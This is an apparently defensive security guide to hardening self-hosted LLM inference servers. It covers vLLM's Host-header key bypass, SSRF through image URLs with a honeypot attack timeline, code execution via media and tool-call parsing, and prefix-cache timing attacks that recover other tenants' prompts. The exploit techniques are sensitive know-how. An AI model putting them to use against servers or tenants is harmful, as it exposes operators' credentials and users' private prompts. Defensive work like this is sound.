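The flaw arose because vLLM's key check and Starlette, the Python web framework underneath its server, took a request's path from different places. An HTTP request carries the path in its first line and the website's name in a separate `Host` header. Starlette joined the two to rebuild the full web address. A website's name cannot contain a slash or a question mark, but Starlette accepted a `Host` header that did, so an attacker could use one to change the path in the rebuilt address. As GitHub's *vLLM* (2026) explains, the key check read the path from that address, found no guarded prefix and let the request through. Starlette then chose the endpoint by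 the real path, so the request reached a guarded function without a key.

STRIDE-per-interaction suits faults like this one because an analyst finds the flaw by asking whether the key check and the routing code use the same path.

The flaw has a CVSS score of 9.1. That overstates the added risk to a server with nothing in front of it, at least in versions such as 0.16, where anyone could already use the model through `/invocations` without a key. On such a server, the bypass also gave access to functions that existed only under `/v1`, such as audio transcription. The flaw mattered more to operators who had blocked the endpoints that didn't require a key and relied on the key to protect the rest.

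The security company X41 D-Sec found the problem on 27 January 2026 while auditing other source code, and reported it to Starlette's developers a week later. The fix came out on 21 May. According to X41 D-Sec's *Request Host Header not Validated in Starlette* (2026), several other popular open-source projects made the same mistake of using the rebuilt path to decide access. The underlying flaw has its own number, CVE-2026-48710, and OSV's *BadHost* (2026) records it under that nickname. vLLM also changed its own check to read the path directly from the request, as Miggo's *CVE-2026-48746* describes.

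Servers behind nginx were never vulnerable, because nginx rejects a malformed `Host` header. This protected them during the four months between the discovery and the fix, when their operators could not have known there was anything to patch.

Red Hat's 0.18.0 is in the affected range, but OSV's *vLLM* (2026) links to four Red Hat security notices about this CVE. Users of that product should check the notice for their exact image.

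### The gRPC port has no key at all

vLLM can also accept requests over gRPC, a protocol that lets one program call functions in another across a network. This interface uses its own port and exists only if the operator starts vLLM with `--grpc-port`. It has no authentication and no encryption, and the HTTP server's API key has no effect on it.

A caller who reaches the port can run the model, pause generation, put the engine to sleep, start any weight updates the operator has configured, and in some deployments shut the engine down. The port is meant for programs that run close together on a trusted network.

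The gRPC server listens on the same network address as the HTTP server. If the proxy runs on a different machine, vLLM has to listen on an address the proxy can reach, which makes the gRPC port reachable there too. A caller can connect to that port directly and bypass the proxy's rules, so a firewall has to block it.

### How Ollama and SGLang compare

Ollama doesn't check for an API key, so its security depends on limiting who can reach it. Local AI Master advises binding it explicitly to the loopback address, which only programs on the same computer can use, and blocking its port, 11434, at the firewall. If somebody changes the address so that a colleague can use the model, anyone else who can reach the server can use it too. Chan's *Ollama Security 2026* recommends keeping Ollama on the loopback address and using nginx to check a key and encrypt the connection. Without these protections,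 anonymous callers can exploit any flaw in Ollama, including CVE-2026-7482, which lets them read the server's memory. That memory can include API keys and other people's conversations.

SGLang now restricts control functions more strictly than vLLM does. Park (2026), in *SGLang v1.0.0 공개*, reports that version 1.0.0, released on 4 December 2026, requires a separate administrator key instead of a customer's key for administrative paths, including those for updating weights and loading LoRA adapters. If the operator never sets an administrator key, these functions are unavailable, which is a safer default than vLLM's open `/update_weights`.

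The same SGLang release also replaced the project's old gateway with a new router, a program that spreads requests over several servers. LMSYS's *Announcing SGLang v1.0* (2026), the project's announcement, says that the router does not yet support TLS (the encryption behind https addresses) or rate limiting. Park adds that it does not check clients' API keys. An operator who swaps the old gateway for the new router and changes nothing else may therefore lose TLS, rate limiting and API key checks.

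### A proxy that forwards named paths only

All three servers therefore benefit from the control proposed for the edge, a reverse proxy with an allowlist of paths. The proxy blocks any path not on the list, which reverses vLLM's rule, so an endpoint added in a later release stays closed until someone opens it. vLLM's developers call this the most effective approach, and Elastic, a search and security software company, puts the secret token in nginx in its instructions for connecting to vLLM.

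The example firm's customers need only chat. A minimal nginx configuration for them could look like this, with placeholders for the keys and addresses:

```nginx
map $http_authorization $tenant {
    default                     "";
    "~^Bearer LAW_FIRM_KEY$"    law_firm;
    "~^Bearer INSURER_KEY$"     insurer;
}

server {
    listen 443 ssl;
    ssl_certificate     /etc/nginx/tls/server.crt;
    ssl_certificate_key /etc/nginx/tls/server.key;

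    location = /v1/chat/completions {
        if ($tenant = "") { return 401; }
        proxy_set_header Authorization "Bearer VLLM_KEY";
        proxy_pass http://10.0.0.5:8000/v1/chat/completions;
        proxy_buffering off;
        proxy_read_timeout 300s;
    }

    location / { return 404; }
}
```

The first block maps each customer's key to a name. The equals sign after `location` makes nginx match that path exactly, and the last rule returns 404 for every other path, including `/invocations` and `/pause`. nginx replaces the customer's key with vLLM's own before forwarding the request, so customers never learn vLLM's key. Because `proxy_pass` includes the full path, nginx sends vLLM that path rather than the client's spelling of it.

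The two lines about buffering and time-outs change nginx's defaults. Without them, nginx collects a response before passing it on, which stops chat answers from appearing word by word, and it gives up if the server sends nothing for 60 seconds. The lines have nothing to do with security, but people who leave them out tend to remove the proxy again.

Rate limits also belong in the proxy. Because the proxy identifies the customer making each call, it can write the name in `$tenant` to the access log. Separate keys let the firm cancel a leaked key without cutting off the other customer.

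The firm's monitoring machine has to read `/metrics`. If it can connect to vLLM directly, anyone who breaks into it can also call `/pause`. A second nginx port, open only to the monitoring machine and forwarding only `/metrics`, prevents this.

### Making sure that nobody goes round the proxy

An allowlist does not stop someone on the internal network from connecting directly to vLLM's port, so the firewall on the vLLM machine should accept connections to that port only from the proxy. The configuration above gives vLLM a key that only the proxy knows. This helps a little, but vLLM checks the key only on paths with the guarded prefixes.

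Mutual TLS closes the rest of the gap by requiring the client, as well as the server, to present a certificate. If the vLLM machine accepts only the proxy's certificate, an intruder on another machine cannot call any path on the HTTP port, including `/pause` and `/invocations`. TLS also encrypts prompts and answers between the two machines, which the `http://` address in the example leaves readable. The firm can run a second small proxy on the vLLM machine to check the client certificate. By default, nginx does not verify the certificate of the server it forwards to, so an impostor could stand in for vLLM unless the operator sets `proxy_ssl_verify on`.

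A proxy can also break authentication that worked without it. GPUStack, a tool for managing GPUs and the models on them, had a flaw that gave anyone administrator rights when a reverse proxy ran on the same machine. *GPUStack CVE-2026-102895* (Suriq's Jack, 2026) reports that attackers have exploited it. The flaw probably arose because GPUStack trusted requests from its own machine, and the proxy made every request it forwarded look local. vLLM does not have this problem because its key check does not use the caller's address. The operator should still check any dashboard or management tool that shares the proxy.

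### Does a gateway give attackers a better target?

Some engineers object that a gateway moves the risk instead of removing it, because the gateway is exposed to the internet, handles every prompt, and may hold more credentials than the server behind it. The evidence comes mainly from LiteLLM, a popular open-source gateway that gives applications a single interface to more than 100 model providers. It therefore stores an API key for each provider the company uses.

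*Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) describes a study by the cloud-security company Wiz of 3,074 LiteLLM servers on the public internet. About 295 of them (9.6%) either accepted the example administrator key, `sk-1234`, or required no key. Where nobody had configured authentication, LiteLLM treated every caller as an administrator.

Wiz also looked for flaws in the code, with the help of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, and found two that received CVE numbers:

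- CVE-2026-59822 was in the endpoint for MCP (Model Context Protocol), a standard for connecting models to outside tools. The endpoint accepted LiteLLM's own keys as well as tokens meant for services such as GitHub. When a token failed as a LiteLLM key, the code assumed that it belonged to an outside service and opened a session anyway, so any made-up token worked. The caller could then use whatever tools the company had made available to all users.
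- CVE-2026-59821 let an administrator run code on the host with full system rights. LiteLLM allows administrators to write their own filters for prompts in Python, and it ran that Python without containing it.

The second flaw requires an administrator's key, but on servers that accepted `sk-1234` or no key, anyone could act as an administrator and take over the machine. Attackers have used the MCP flaw. Wiz saw attempts on its honeypots, and the American cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities. LiteLLM has fixed both flaws, but it still lets administrators forward requests to any address they choose. Shriki shows that an intruder with administrator rights can use this feature to steal cloud credentials.

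Researchers at another security company, Check Point, published two more flaws in October 2026. CVE-2026-35029 let any user with an account change the gateway's configuration and use that to take it over, because LiteLLM did not check whether the user was an administrator. CVE-2026-59823 let an attacker redirect the gateway's outgoing requests and collect the provider keys they carried. Palmer (2026), in *Warning Over High-Risk Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM Gateway Tool*, reports that version 1.83.9 fixes both. Attackers have separately compromised the LiteLLM package.

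The 9.6% figure applies only to gateways that anyone on the internet can reach. Some of those are probably abandoned experiments, and gateways inside company networks may be better or worse. The figure also doesn't measure how often a gateway makes a deployment less safe, because Wiz had no comparison group of servers without one. The study does show that a gateway with a default key can be a shorter route to the host than vLLM's open endpoints are.

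That argument is good against a gateway with many features but weak against a plain proxy. Wiz and Check Point found LiteLLM's flaws in its tool connections, custom Python filters, configuration interface and handling of outgoing requests. The nginx configuration above has none of these, and the only secrets it holds are two customers' keys, vLLM's key and a certificate. nginx has had security flaws too, but leaving it out would expose `/invocations` and `/pause` to everyone who can reach the server.

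The example firm runs one model for two customers and can manage with nginx and a program that counts tokens from the logs. A company that needs budgets, many providers and self-service keys has good reason to run something like LiteLLM. That company should replace the example key before the first start and put the gateway behind the same kind of allowlist as vLLM, so that customers can reach the chat path but not the MCP endpoint or the configuration interface. The allowlist would have kept outsiders from exploiting CVE-2026-59822 and probably CVE-2026-35029. It would not necessarily have stopped CVE-2026-59823, because it does not inspect the contents of the requests it lets through.

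## What can a hostile request make the server fetch or run?

A request with a valid key and a permitted path can still contain an attack on the server. To process the request's contents, the API server has to download and decode images, fill in templates and parse the model's output. Because the example firm accepts image addresses, the insurer can choose an address for the firm's server to visit.

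### How an image address becomes network access

In a normal request, the `image_url` field holds the address of a picture on a public website. The API server looks up the site's IP address in the domain name system (DNS). It then connects, sends an HTTP GET request, decodes the reply as an image and gives the result to the model.

In server-side request forgery (SSRF), the attacker supplies an address that the server can reach but the attacker cannot, such as `http://127.0.0.1:6379`, which is port 6379 on the server's own machine. Even if the attacker never sees the reply, an error message or a delay often shows whether anything is listening there. Some internal services also act on a plain GET request without a password, because their owners assumed that only trusted machines could connect. In STRIDE terms, this is elevation of privilege, because the attacker gains the server's network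 access, and usually also information disclosure.

The most valuable target is often the cloud provider's metadata service. AWS's *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities* explains that Amazon's service, at 169.254.169.254, answers only software on the same virtual machine and issues temporary credentials. If an inference server's credentials allow more than downloading weights, one request that fetches them can expose much of the company's cloud account.

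### The attack on LMDeploy

LMDeploy, from Shanghai AI Laboratory, had this flaw (CVE-2026-33626) in every version before 0.12.3. According to the project's advisory, reproduced in GCVE's *GHSA-6W67-HWM5-92MQ* (2026), the flaw was in a function that fetched any address beginning with "http" without checking where it led. By default, the server also listened on all network interfaces and required no API key.

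The cloud-security company Sysdig put a vulnerable copy online as a honeypot soon after the advisory appeared on GitHub's main list. On 22 April 2026, ten requests arrived from one address in Hong Kong within about eight and a half minutes. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) describes all ten:

| Time (UTC) | How the attacker sent it | Target | Likely purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 03:35:22 | Image address | AWS metadata service | Steal cloud credentials |
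| 03:37:45 | Image address | Port 6379 on the server | Look for Redis, an in-memory database |
| 03:41:07 | Image address | A callback site on the internet | Confirm that the server makes the fetch |
| By 03:41:58 | Direct request | `/` | Look at the server |
| By 03:41:58 | Direct request | `/openapi.json` | List the server's endpoints |
| By 03:41:58 | Direct request | Chat with a second model, no image | See whether it answers |
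| 03:42:35 | Direct request | `/distserve/p2p_drop_connect` | Test an administrative function |
| 03:43:17 | Image address | Port 8080 on the server | Look for an administrative web page |
| 03:43:36 | Image address | Port 3306 on the server | Look for a MySQL database |
| 03:43:53 | Image address | Port 80 on the server | Look for a web server |

Only six of the ten requests used the SSRF flaw. The attacker called the administrative function directly, so a proxy with a path allowlist would have blocked that call. The function disconnects one engine from another in a cluster that runs prefill and decoding separately. It needs an engine identifier, but the attacker sent an empty message, so the call was probably a test of whether the endpoint was open.

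The attacker seems to have worked from the advisory, because the first request uses the same model name and metadata address as the advisory's example. Sysdig interprets the last three requests as a scripted port scan, but they came 17 to 19 seconds apart, which would also fit a person typing or an AI agent.

The attacker got nothing of value from the honeypot. The advisory's proof shows that LMDeploy contacts an address the attacker chooses, but not that credentials come back. An image decoder would normally reject a list of credentials because it is text, so the attacker would need a way to get that text into an answer or an error message.

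### How fast was the attack?

Sysdig's headline figure of 12 hours and 31 minutes is the time between the advisory's appearance on GitHub's main list, at 15:04 on 21 April, and the attack. The LMDeploy project had already published the advisory in its own repository at 15:09 on 18 April, three and a half days before the attack. Sysdig discloses this, and counts from the later time because GitHub offers no easy way to search advisories in individual repositories. That starting point is reasonable for an attacker who reads the main list, but anyone following LMDeploy's repository had much longer to prepare.

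The figure could also be too long, because it measures only how soon somebody attacked one decoy. The honeypot did not exist until after the main advisory, so Sysdig could not have seen earlier attacks on real servers.

Sysdig adds that no public exploit code existed on GitHub or in any major exploit collection. However, MITRE's official record, *CVE-2026-33626*, includes an assessment made almost ten hours before the attack that marks a proof of concept as available and links to the project's advisory. Both accounts can be correct if the advisory was the proof of concept, since it contained a complete example request. Whichever starting point an operator counts from, the attack came within four days, so a monthly patching schedule would have been too slow.

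### Blocking private addresses, and two ways round the check

LMDeploy 0.12.3 resolves the hostname in an image URL and refuses to fetch the image if the IP address is not publicly reachable. The lookup is necessary because anyone can register an innocent-looking domain name and point it at 127.0.0.1. According to Sysdig, this check blocks every internal address that the attacker tried.

An attacker could still get past the check with a redirect, a reply that sends the client to another address. OX Security's *CVE-2026-63764* describes the attack. The attacker gives the address of a public website they control, which passes the check, and that site redirects the server to the metadata service. LMDeploy followed such redirects without checking the new address. OX Security reproduced this on version 0.14.0, the newest at the time. George Chen had reported the problem privately on 12 June 2026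 and published it on 18 July after getting no reply. Two days later the developers added a fix that checks every address in a chain of redirects, but no numbered release included it when OX Security wrote. Until one did, operators had to run unreleased code or block the traffic elsewhere.

The sample code in LMDeploy's original advisory is vulnerable to DNS rebinding. It looks up the name to check it, then lets the HTTP library look it up again for the fetch, so an attacker who runs the domain's DNS can answer with a public address the first time and a private one the second. Connecting to the exact IP address that passed the check prevents this. The sample code also checks only IPv4 addresses, although the fetch may use IPv6, and AWS's *IMDSv2* lists an IPv6 address that operators can enable for the metadata service.

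### vLLM's domain allowlist

vLLM had the same basic flaw from version 0.5.0 onwards. OSV's *GHSA-3f6c-7fw2-ppm4* (2025) gives an example from llm-d clusters: an attacker could make vLLM call an internal service and report false figures for KV cache use, which might lead the cluster to add or remove servers wrongly. In version 0.11.0, vLLM added the `--allowed-media-domains` setting, which limits fetches to the domains the operator lists. Upgrading is therefore not enough, because the operator also has to supply the list.

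Researchers have since found three ways round the allowlist:

- **CVE-2026-24779 (January 2026).** vLLM checked the address with one piece of software and fetched it with another. As GitLab's *CVE-2026-24779* (2026) explains, the two treated backslashes differently, so an attacker could write an address that the check took for an allowed site and the fetch took for a different one. Version 0.14.1 fixed this, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-24779 Detail*, an entry in the American government's vulnerability database.
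- **CVE-2026-25960.** The repair left one of vLLM's two loading functions with the same kind of mismatch, as Corgea's *vLLM has SSRF Protection Bypass* describes. Averlon's *CVE-2026-25960* gives 0.17.0 as the fixed version.
- **CVE-2026-73560 (August 2026).** The code for one model family, MiMo-V2-Omni, fetched images and audio without using vLLM's common loader, so the allowlist had no effect on it. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-73560* (2026) notes that it also let clients read any file on the host that the vLLM process could read. Version 0.26.0 fixed it.

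The two parsing flaws resemble the `Host` header flaw that let callers bypass the API key check, because in each case the code that checked the text interpreted it differently from the code that acted on it. Parsing the address once and using that result for both steps would prevent this. Preventing flaws like the MiMo one requires checking that every new model's code uses the common loader. Red Hat's vLLM 0.18.0 is recent enough to include both parsing fixes but not the MiMo fix, unless Red Hat added it separately.

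Even without bugs, an allowlist is only as good as the domains on it. vLLM's documentation includes `github.com` in its example list, and anyone can upload a file there. An allowed site might also redirect visitors elsewhere, so vLLM suggests turning redirects off. For the example firm, the settings could be:

```bash
VLLM_MEDIA_URL_ALLOW_REDIRECTS=0 vllm serve MODEL \
  --allowed-media-domains images.lawfirm.example images.insurer.example
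```

Refusing redirects will break image links that depend on them, so the customers would have to replace them with direct links. Because the list applies to the whole server, the insurer could also request an image from the law firm's site. If that site grants access based only on the server's network address, the insurer could see images meant only for the law firm. The law firm should require a login or use links that nobody can guess.

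An allowlist also compares names, so whoever controls the DNS of an allowed domain can point it at a private address. For this reason, an allowlist works best alongside a check on the IP address. A service whose customers post images from all over the web can't draw up a useful allowlist, but it could have customers send the image data inside the request so that the server doesn't need to fetch anything.

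### Why IMDSv2 protects the credentials

AWS offers a defence, IMDSv2, that still works if the inference server's own checks fail. The original version of AWS's metadata service, IMDSv1, returns credentials in reply to a plain GET. IMDSv2 requires a program to send a PUT request for a token first, then include the token in a header of each GET. LMDeploy's image loader sends only GETs, and the attacker controls the address but not the headers, so the attacker can't obtain or use a token, even with a redirect.

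AWS's *Configure the Instance Metadata Service options* explains that an operator can make the token optional or required. If it is optional, IMDSv1 requests still succeed and the attack still works. Amazon Linux 2023 requires the token by default, but operators should check the setting on machines that run other images or were set up years ago.

A second setting, the hop limit, controls how many network hops the reply containing the token can travel. Sysdig recommends a limit of 1, which keeps the token from reaching containers on Docker's default network. Amazon Linux 2023 sets the limit to 2 so that containers can use the service. The limit adds little protection against an image loader that can't request a token, but it matters more if an attacker is already running code inside a container, because that code can send the PUT request for a token.

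IMDSv2 also rejects token requests that carry an `X-Forwarded-For` header, according to AWS's *How Instance Metadata Service Version 2 works*. Reverse proxies often add this header, so the rule stops some misconfigured proxies from fetching a token for an outsider.

Sysdig considers requiring IMDSv2 the most worthwhile single control against this class of flaw. That seems right for cloud credentials, because it would have made the first of the ten requests fail. It would not have stopped the probes for Redis, MySQL and the other ports. Those services need their own passwords, and egress filtering can stop fetches that get past the server's checks.

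### Running code through media, embeddings and model output

A client who can make the server fetch something gains some of the server's network access, and one who can exploit the code that processes the data may be able to run programs on the host. Several such flaws have appeared in optional features, so whether a server was vulnerable depended on its settings as well as its version.

| Flaw | What had to be true | Fix |
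|---|---|---|
| Video decoding in vLLM (CVE-2026-22778) | The server offered a model that accepts video | 0.14.1 |
| Prompt embeddings in vLLM (CVE-2025-62164) | The embeddings feature was on | Off by default from 0.11.1; missing check added in 0.13.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder tool calls in vLLM (CVE-2025-9141) | Tool calling was on, with the Qwen3-Coder parser | 0.10.1.1 |
| Custom logit processors in SGLang (CVE-2026-7304) | The operator had enabled them in its multimodal generation mode | None when the flaw became public in May 2026 |

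The video attack combined two flaws. vLLM passed videos to the OpenCV library, which contained a version of the video software FFmpeg that could write past the end of a block of memory. To exploit this, an attacker has to know where other data sits in memory, and operating systems randomise those locations. But when a client sent an invalid image, vLLM's error message included a memory address. GCVE's *GHSA-4R2X-XPJR-7CVV* (2026) estimates that this reduced the number of possible locations from four billion to about eight.

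An API key did not prevent the attack, because `/invocations` accepted the same videos without one. The domain allowlist would have stopped vLLM from downloading a video from the attacker's site, but probably not from decoding one sent in the request itself. The example firm's model doesn't accept video, so the firm would have been safe from the full attack, but an old version of vLLM could still have revealed memory addresses when it failed to process an image. The vulnerable code was in a library bundled with OpenCV, so a security scan that lists only Python packages could easily miss it.

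Some clients send prompt embeddings, the lists of numbers a model first makes from tokens, instead of text. vLLM loaded these with a PyTorch option that stops a file from running code while the program reads it, but the option did not protect against invalid numbers. An attacker could send the embeddings as a sparse tensor, a format that stores only the non-zero values and their positions. Corgea's *vLLM deserialization vulnerability leading to DoS and potential RCE* explains that PyTorch 2.8.0 had stopped checking by default whether those positions were valid. When vLLM expanded the tensor, an invalid position made it write outside the tensor's memory, which could crash the server and might have let the attacker run code.

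Version 0.11.1 only turned the feature off by default. An operator who turned it back on remained vulnerable until 0.13.0 added the check, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-56340*. That follow-up record dates from June 2026, so an operator who had read only the original record would have thought 0.11.1 was enough.

The tool-call flaw was in how the server parsed the model's output. To use a tool, a model writes the tool's name and arguments as text, which the server converts into structured data. For arguments of an unrecognised type, vLLM's Qwen3-Coder parser used Python's `eval()`, which runs text as code. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2014* (2026), any user who could get the model to write code as an argument could run it on the server. Clients normally describe the tools in their own requests, so an attacker could probably supply the unrecognised type as well. The server's parsers should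 treat the model's output as untrusted input, just like text from a client.

SGLang's custom logit processors are small programs that change how likely the model is to choose each token. Clients send them as serialized Python objects, and SGLang rebuilt these without checking them, which could run an attacker's code. CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, reported this in *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026), having received no reply from SGLang's developers. Operators whose customers don't fully trust one another should leave this feature off even in a patched version, because it is designed to run code that clients supply.

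### Chat templates

A chat template turns a conversation into the single text that the model reads. Templates are written in Jinja, a small programming language with loops, so a hostile template can keep a processor busy or fill the server's memory. Older versions of vLLM let clients supply a template in the request. Corgea lists the resulting flaw, CVE-2025-61620, as denial of service, not code execution.

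Clients could have bypassed a proxy that blocked only the top-level `chat_template` field. If they put a field of the same name inside `chat_template_kwargs`, vLLM would use the nested template instead. The fix, described in Miggo's *CVE-2025-61620*, makes vLLM refuse templates from clients unless the operator turns on a setting to trust them.

SGLang had a more serious template flaw, CVE-2026-5760, in its `/v1/rerank` endpoint, which sorts documents by how well they match a query. The endpoint processed templates without a sandbox to restrict what their code could do, so a hostile template could run any Python code. CERT/CC explains that the template came from the model file, so the attacker first had to get the operator to load a malicious model. An ordinary request to the endpoint then ran the template's code. Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760* lists versions before 0.5.11 as affected.

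The example firm can leave tool calling, prompt embeddings and client-supplied templates turned off, and its deployment script can block vLLM from starting if any of them is enabled. The firm can't turn off image decoding because its customers use it. So when an image library has a security flaw, the firm needs to install the fix within days, even if vLLM's next release is two weeks away.

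## Can one tenant read, alter or stall another tenant's requests?

The insurer and the law firm in the example both have valid keys, and the engine processes their requests side by side. The insurer can therefore learn about the law firm's requests without breaking in, from how quickly the server answers. Some valid requests can also disturb the parts of the engine that the two customers share.

### How vLLM recognises text it has already processed

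vLLM computes a hash for each full block of the KV cache. vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching* gives the ingredients:

block hash = hash(previous block's hash, this block's tokens, extra values)

The extra values include the LoRA adapter in use and a hash of any image. Each block's hash includes the previous block's hash, so it depends on everything from the first token onwards. If two prompts differ in their first word, none of their blocks match, even if the next 5,000 words are identical. This is necessary because a token's keys and values depend on all the tokens before it.

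vLLM caches only full blocks. If the law firm sends a prompt of 40 tokens, vLLM can cache the first 32 straight away, and it caches the last eight once the answer has filled up the third block. The cache therefore contains answers as well as prompts. When a request finishes, its blocks stay available until vLLM needs the memory, and vLLM evicts the least recently used ones first.

If two different blocks had the same hash, vLLM could use one customer's cache for another customer's request. Since version 0.11, vLLM has used SHA-256 by default, which makes such a collision practically impossible. Operators can choose xxhash instead, which is faster but not cryptographically secure, so a shared server should keep the default.

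### Guessing a prompt from the wait for the first token

Reusing blocks skips part of prefill, so the first token arrives sooner. Anyone who can send requests to the same server can measure the difference, and the resulting leak is CVE-2025-46570.

*Mirage* (2026) describes an attack in which the attacker adds a guess to the known beginning of a prompt and times the first token of the reply. A fast reply suggests that someone has recently sent the same text. The attacker then keeps the correct guess and tries the next piece. The attack also works on SGLang, which organises its cache as a tree instead of using block hashes. Each attempt needs only one output token, as *InputSnatch* (2024) points out. *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024) names two targets: other users' prompts and the private system prompts that companies write for their assistants.

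The layout of a prompt largely determines how exposed it is. Suppose the law firm sends a standard contract with the client's name near the top, followed by 2,000 tokens of boilerplate. If the insurer knows the template, it can try one name after another. With the right name, all the later blocks match too, so the first token arrives much sooner. If the name came at the end, a correct guess would save at most one block of work, which would be much harder to detect.

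Open-ended guessing is harder because the attacker has to guess a whole block correctly to get a match. If two tokens in a block are unknown and each has 1,000 plausible values, there are a million combinations to try. The attacker's own requests are also cached, so a second try at the same guess will be fast whether or not the law firm ever sent that text. This means the attacker can't simply repeat a measurement to average out the noise.

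*Governing the KV Cache* (2026) tested vLLM 0.26.0 on an A100 GPU. Caching a shared prefix of 2,119 tokens cut the time to first token to 22% of the uncached time, and caching one of 1,447 tokens cut it to 37%. These times come from vLLM's internal counters, so they exclude the network delays a real attacker would face. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) also found that hits and misses become easier to tell apart as the prefix gets longer, especially with larger models. The example firm's 405-billion-parameter model is therefore probably a good target.

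Commercial services have had the same problem. Gu, at Stanford University, audited 17 LLM API providers in September and October 2024 and detected prompt caching at eight, seven of which shared the cache across users and organisations. The audit is two years old, so it may not describe those providers today.

### Where the figure of 0.99 comes from

vLLM warns on its *Security* page that an attacker can distinguish cached from uncached text almost perfectly with a prefix of only eight tokens. It reports a ROC AUC of 0.99 and refers readers to research titled *Leaking Secrets from Prefix Caches*. The same figure appears in OSV's *Potential Timing Side-Channel Vulnerability in vLLM's Chunk-Based Prefix Caching*, the advisory for this CVE, where the reporters present it as the result of their own test and describe the set-up.

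ROC AUC measures how well response time separates requests that hit the cache from requests that missed. It is the probability that a randomly chosen hit was faster than a randomly chosen miss, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The advisory reports 0.571 for a one-token prefix and calls this reasonable evidence of a hit, but it is barely better than chance.

The reporters used vLLM 0.5.1 and a compressed 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on one A100. They also reduced the block size from the default of 16 tokens to two. With the default, an eight-token match would not fill a block, so vLLM would have nothing to reuse and the attacker would see no difference. The 0.99 result shows that the leak is real, but it doesn't apply to a server with default settings.

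Even an AUC of 0.99 leaves many false alarms when most guesses are wrong. If the attacker tries 1,000 client names, using a cut-off at which 1% of misses are classified as hits, about ten wrong names will look right, along with the correct one. That may still be enough if the attacker can rule out most of the ten in some other way.

### What a salt costs

OSV lists version 0.9.0 as the fix, but upgrading alone does not close the leak. vLLM now accepts a `cache_salt` field in each request, which is unset by default. vLLM mixes the salt into the hash of the first block. Every later hash depends on the first, so only requests with the same salt can share blocks.

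The salt has to be secret, because an attacker who knows the law firm's salt can put it in their own requests and guess as before. vLLM recommends long random values, such as 43 base64 characters (256 bits), instead of account names. A customer who sends a secret salt is protected even if nobody else uses one. If the firm running the gateway wants to protect customers who forget, the gateway has to add the salt to each request. The short nginx configuration shown earlier does not edit request bodies, so the firm would need a small extra program to do this. Alternatively, it could turn off prefix caching.

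vLLM's own pages disagree about the price. *Automatic Prefix Caching* promises protection without any loss of performance, while the *Security* page warns that salts make the cache less efficient. The second is right whenever users share a prefix. Take 1,000 users whose requests all begin with the same 2,000-token system prompt:

| Salt | Times the server processes the system prompt | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
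| None | 1 | 2,000 |
| One per tenant, with two tenants | 2 | 4,000 |
| One per user | Up to 1,000 | 2,000,000 |

These figures hold only if each copy stays in the cache after its first use, which takes memory. In the 32-layer model from the earlier cache-size calculation, each token needs 131,072 bytes, so one copy of the system prompt takes about 262 megabytes. A thousand copies take 262 gigabytes, more than three 80-gigabyte GPUs can hold even with no model on them. The server would have to evict some copies and recompute them when their users came back, so it could process more than two million tokens.

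A salt per tenant therefore adds almost no computation for the example firm. It doesn't stop one of the law firm's employees from guessing what another has asked. If the law firm has to keep some cases secret from its own staff, a salt per user or per team may be worth the extra computation. vLLM takes only one salt per request and applies it from the first block, so it cannot share the cached system prompt among all users while keeping the rest of each prompt private.

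If a gateway sends all its users' requests to an outside provider through one account, the provider's separation between accounts does not keep those users apart. *CacheProbe* (2026) audits cache isolation in such gateways.

### Two images with the same label

Customers can label an image in the `uuid` field. vLLM then uses the label to find the image in its caches instead of hashing the image, which saves time when a client sends the same large file repeatedly. However, vLLM does not check that the label still belongs to the same image.

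If the law firm sends a scanned contract labelled `page-1`, and the insurer then sends a photograph of a damaged car with the same label, the server uses the contract for both requests. This can happen by accident, and an attacker who can guess labels can cause it deliberately. In STRIDE terms, it is both tampering, because the server silently discards the insurer's photograph, and information disclosure, because the insurer gets an answer about the law firm's document.

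The *Security* page leaves clients to choose random labels that nobody can guess, which protects the law firm only if its own software does so. A salt gives partial protection because it separates the prefix cache, but the collision also affects two other caches, which hold processed images and the image encoder's output. The firm's safest option is to have its gateway remove the `uuid` field. vLLM then goes back to hashing the image, which adds some work to each request.

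### Finding faults with overlapping requests

Timing attacks and label collisions follow from how vLLM is meant to work, whereas Zhao and colleagues' tool, GRIEF, searches for faults in the code that manages shared state. It is a fuzzer, a program that generates many varied inputs and watches for failures. Most fuzzers vary the contents of a single input, but GRIEF also varies how requests overlap. It can move a request a few milliseconds earlier, cancel it halfway through, disconnect a client, or splice two sequences together. It monitors response times, memory use and cache events, and keeps the sequences that strain the server so that it can change them further.

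LLM servers are noisy, so an odd result may mean nothing. GRIEF therefore replays each suspicious sequence with settings that always choose the most likely token. If the answer changes, it finds the first token that differs and compares the log-probabilities that the replay gives to the two candidates:

Δ = log-probability of the replayed token − log-probability of the original token

If the original token was still among the top candidates and Δ is small, the two tokens were nearly tied, and GRIEF treats the difference as harmless. A large Δ suggests something on the server changed the calculation. For faults that show up in the cache's records, GRIEF also requires the anomaly to recur in at least two thirds of the repeat runs.

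The paper's table sorts 13 of the findings by type:

| Type of failure | vLLM | SGLang | Confirmed by developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted or mixed-up state | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Severe slowdowns | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Crashes and hangs | 1 | 1 | 1 |

By July 2026, the researchers' total had risen from 15 to 16, with four CVE numbers, according to the University of Maryland article *New Tool Reveals Hidden Security Risks in AI Systems* (Brachfeld, 2026). The number of confirmed flaws was still ten.

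Most of the tests used a model with 0.5 billion parameters on an H100, one of NVIDIA's fastest data-centre GPUs. Zhao and colleagues argue that the failures reveal weaknesses in the software, since the hardware was nowhere near its limits. Their argument is convincing evidence that the faults exist, but the damage they do may be quite different with a model hundreds of times larger, spread over sixteen GPUs.

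### Wrong answers, and a disputed CVE

To test the corruption fault, Zhao and colleagues gave a larger model, Qwen3-8B, school mathematics problems with known answers. They ran each problem alone, then alongside an ordinary request, then alongside a request that triggered the fault, with ten trials of each.

In one problem, a mother receives 24 baby outfits from a friend, twice as many at a party and another 15 from her own mother, for a total of 87. While the trigger request was running, the model answered 63 in all ten trials because it left out the first 24. The answer was fluent and contained nothing to warn the reader. In another problem, the model found the right answer but then repeated itself until it ran out of space.

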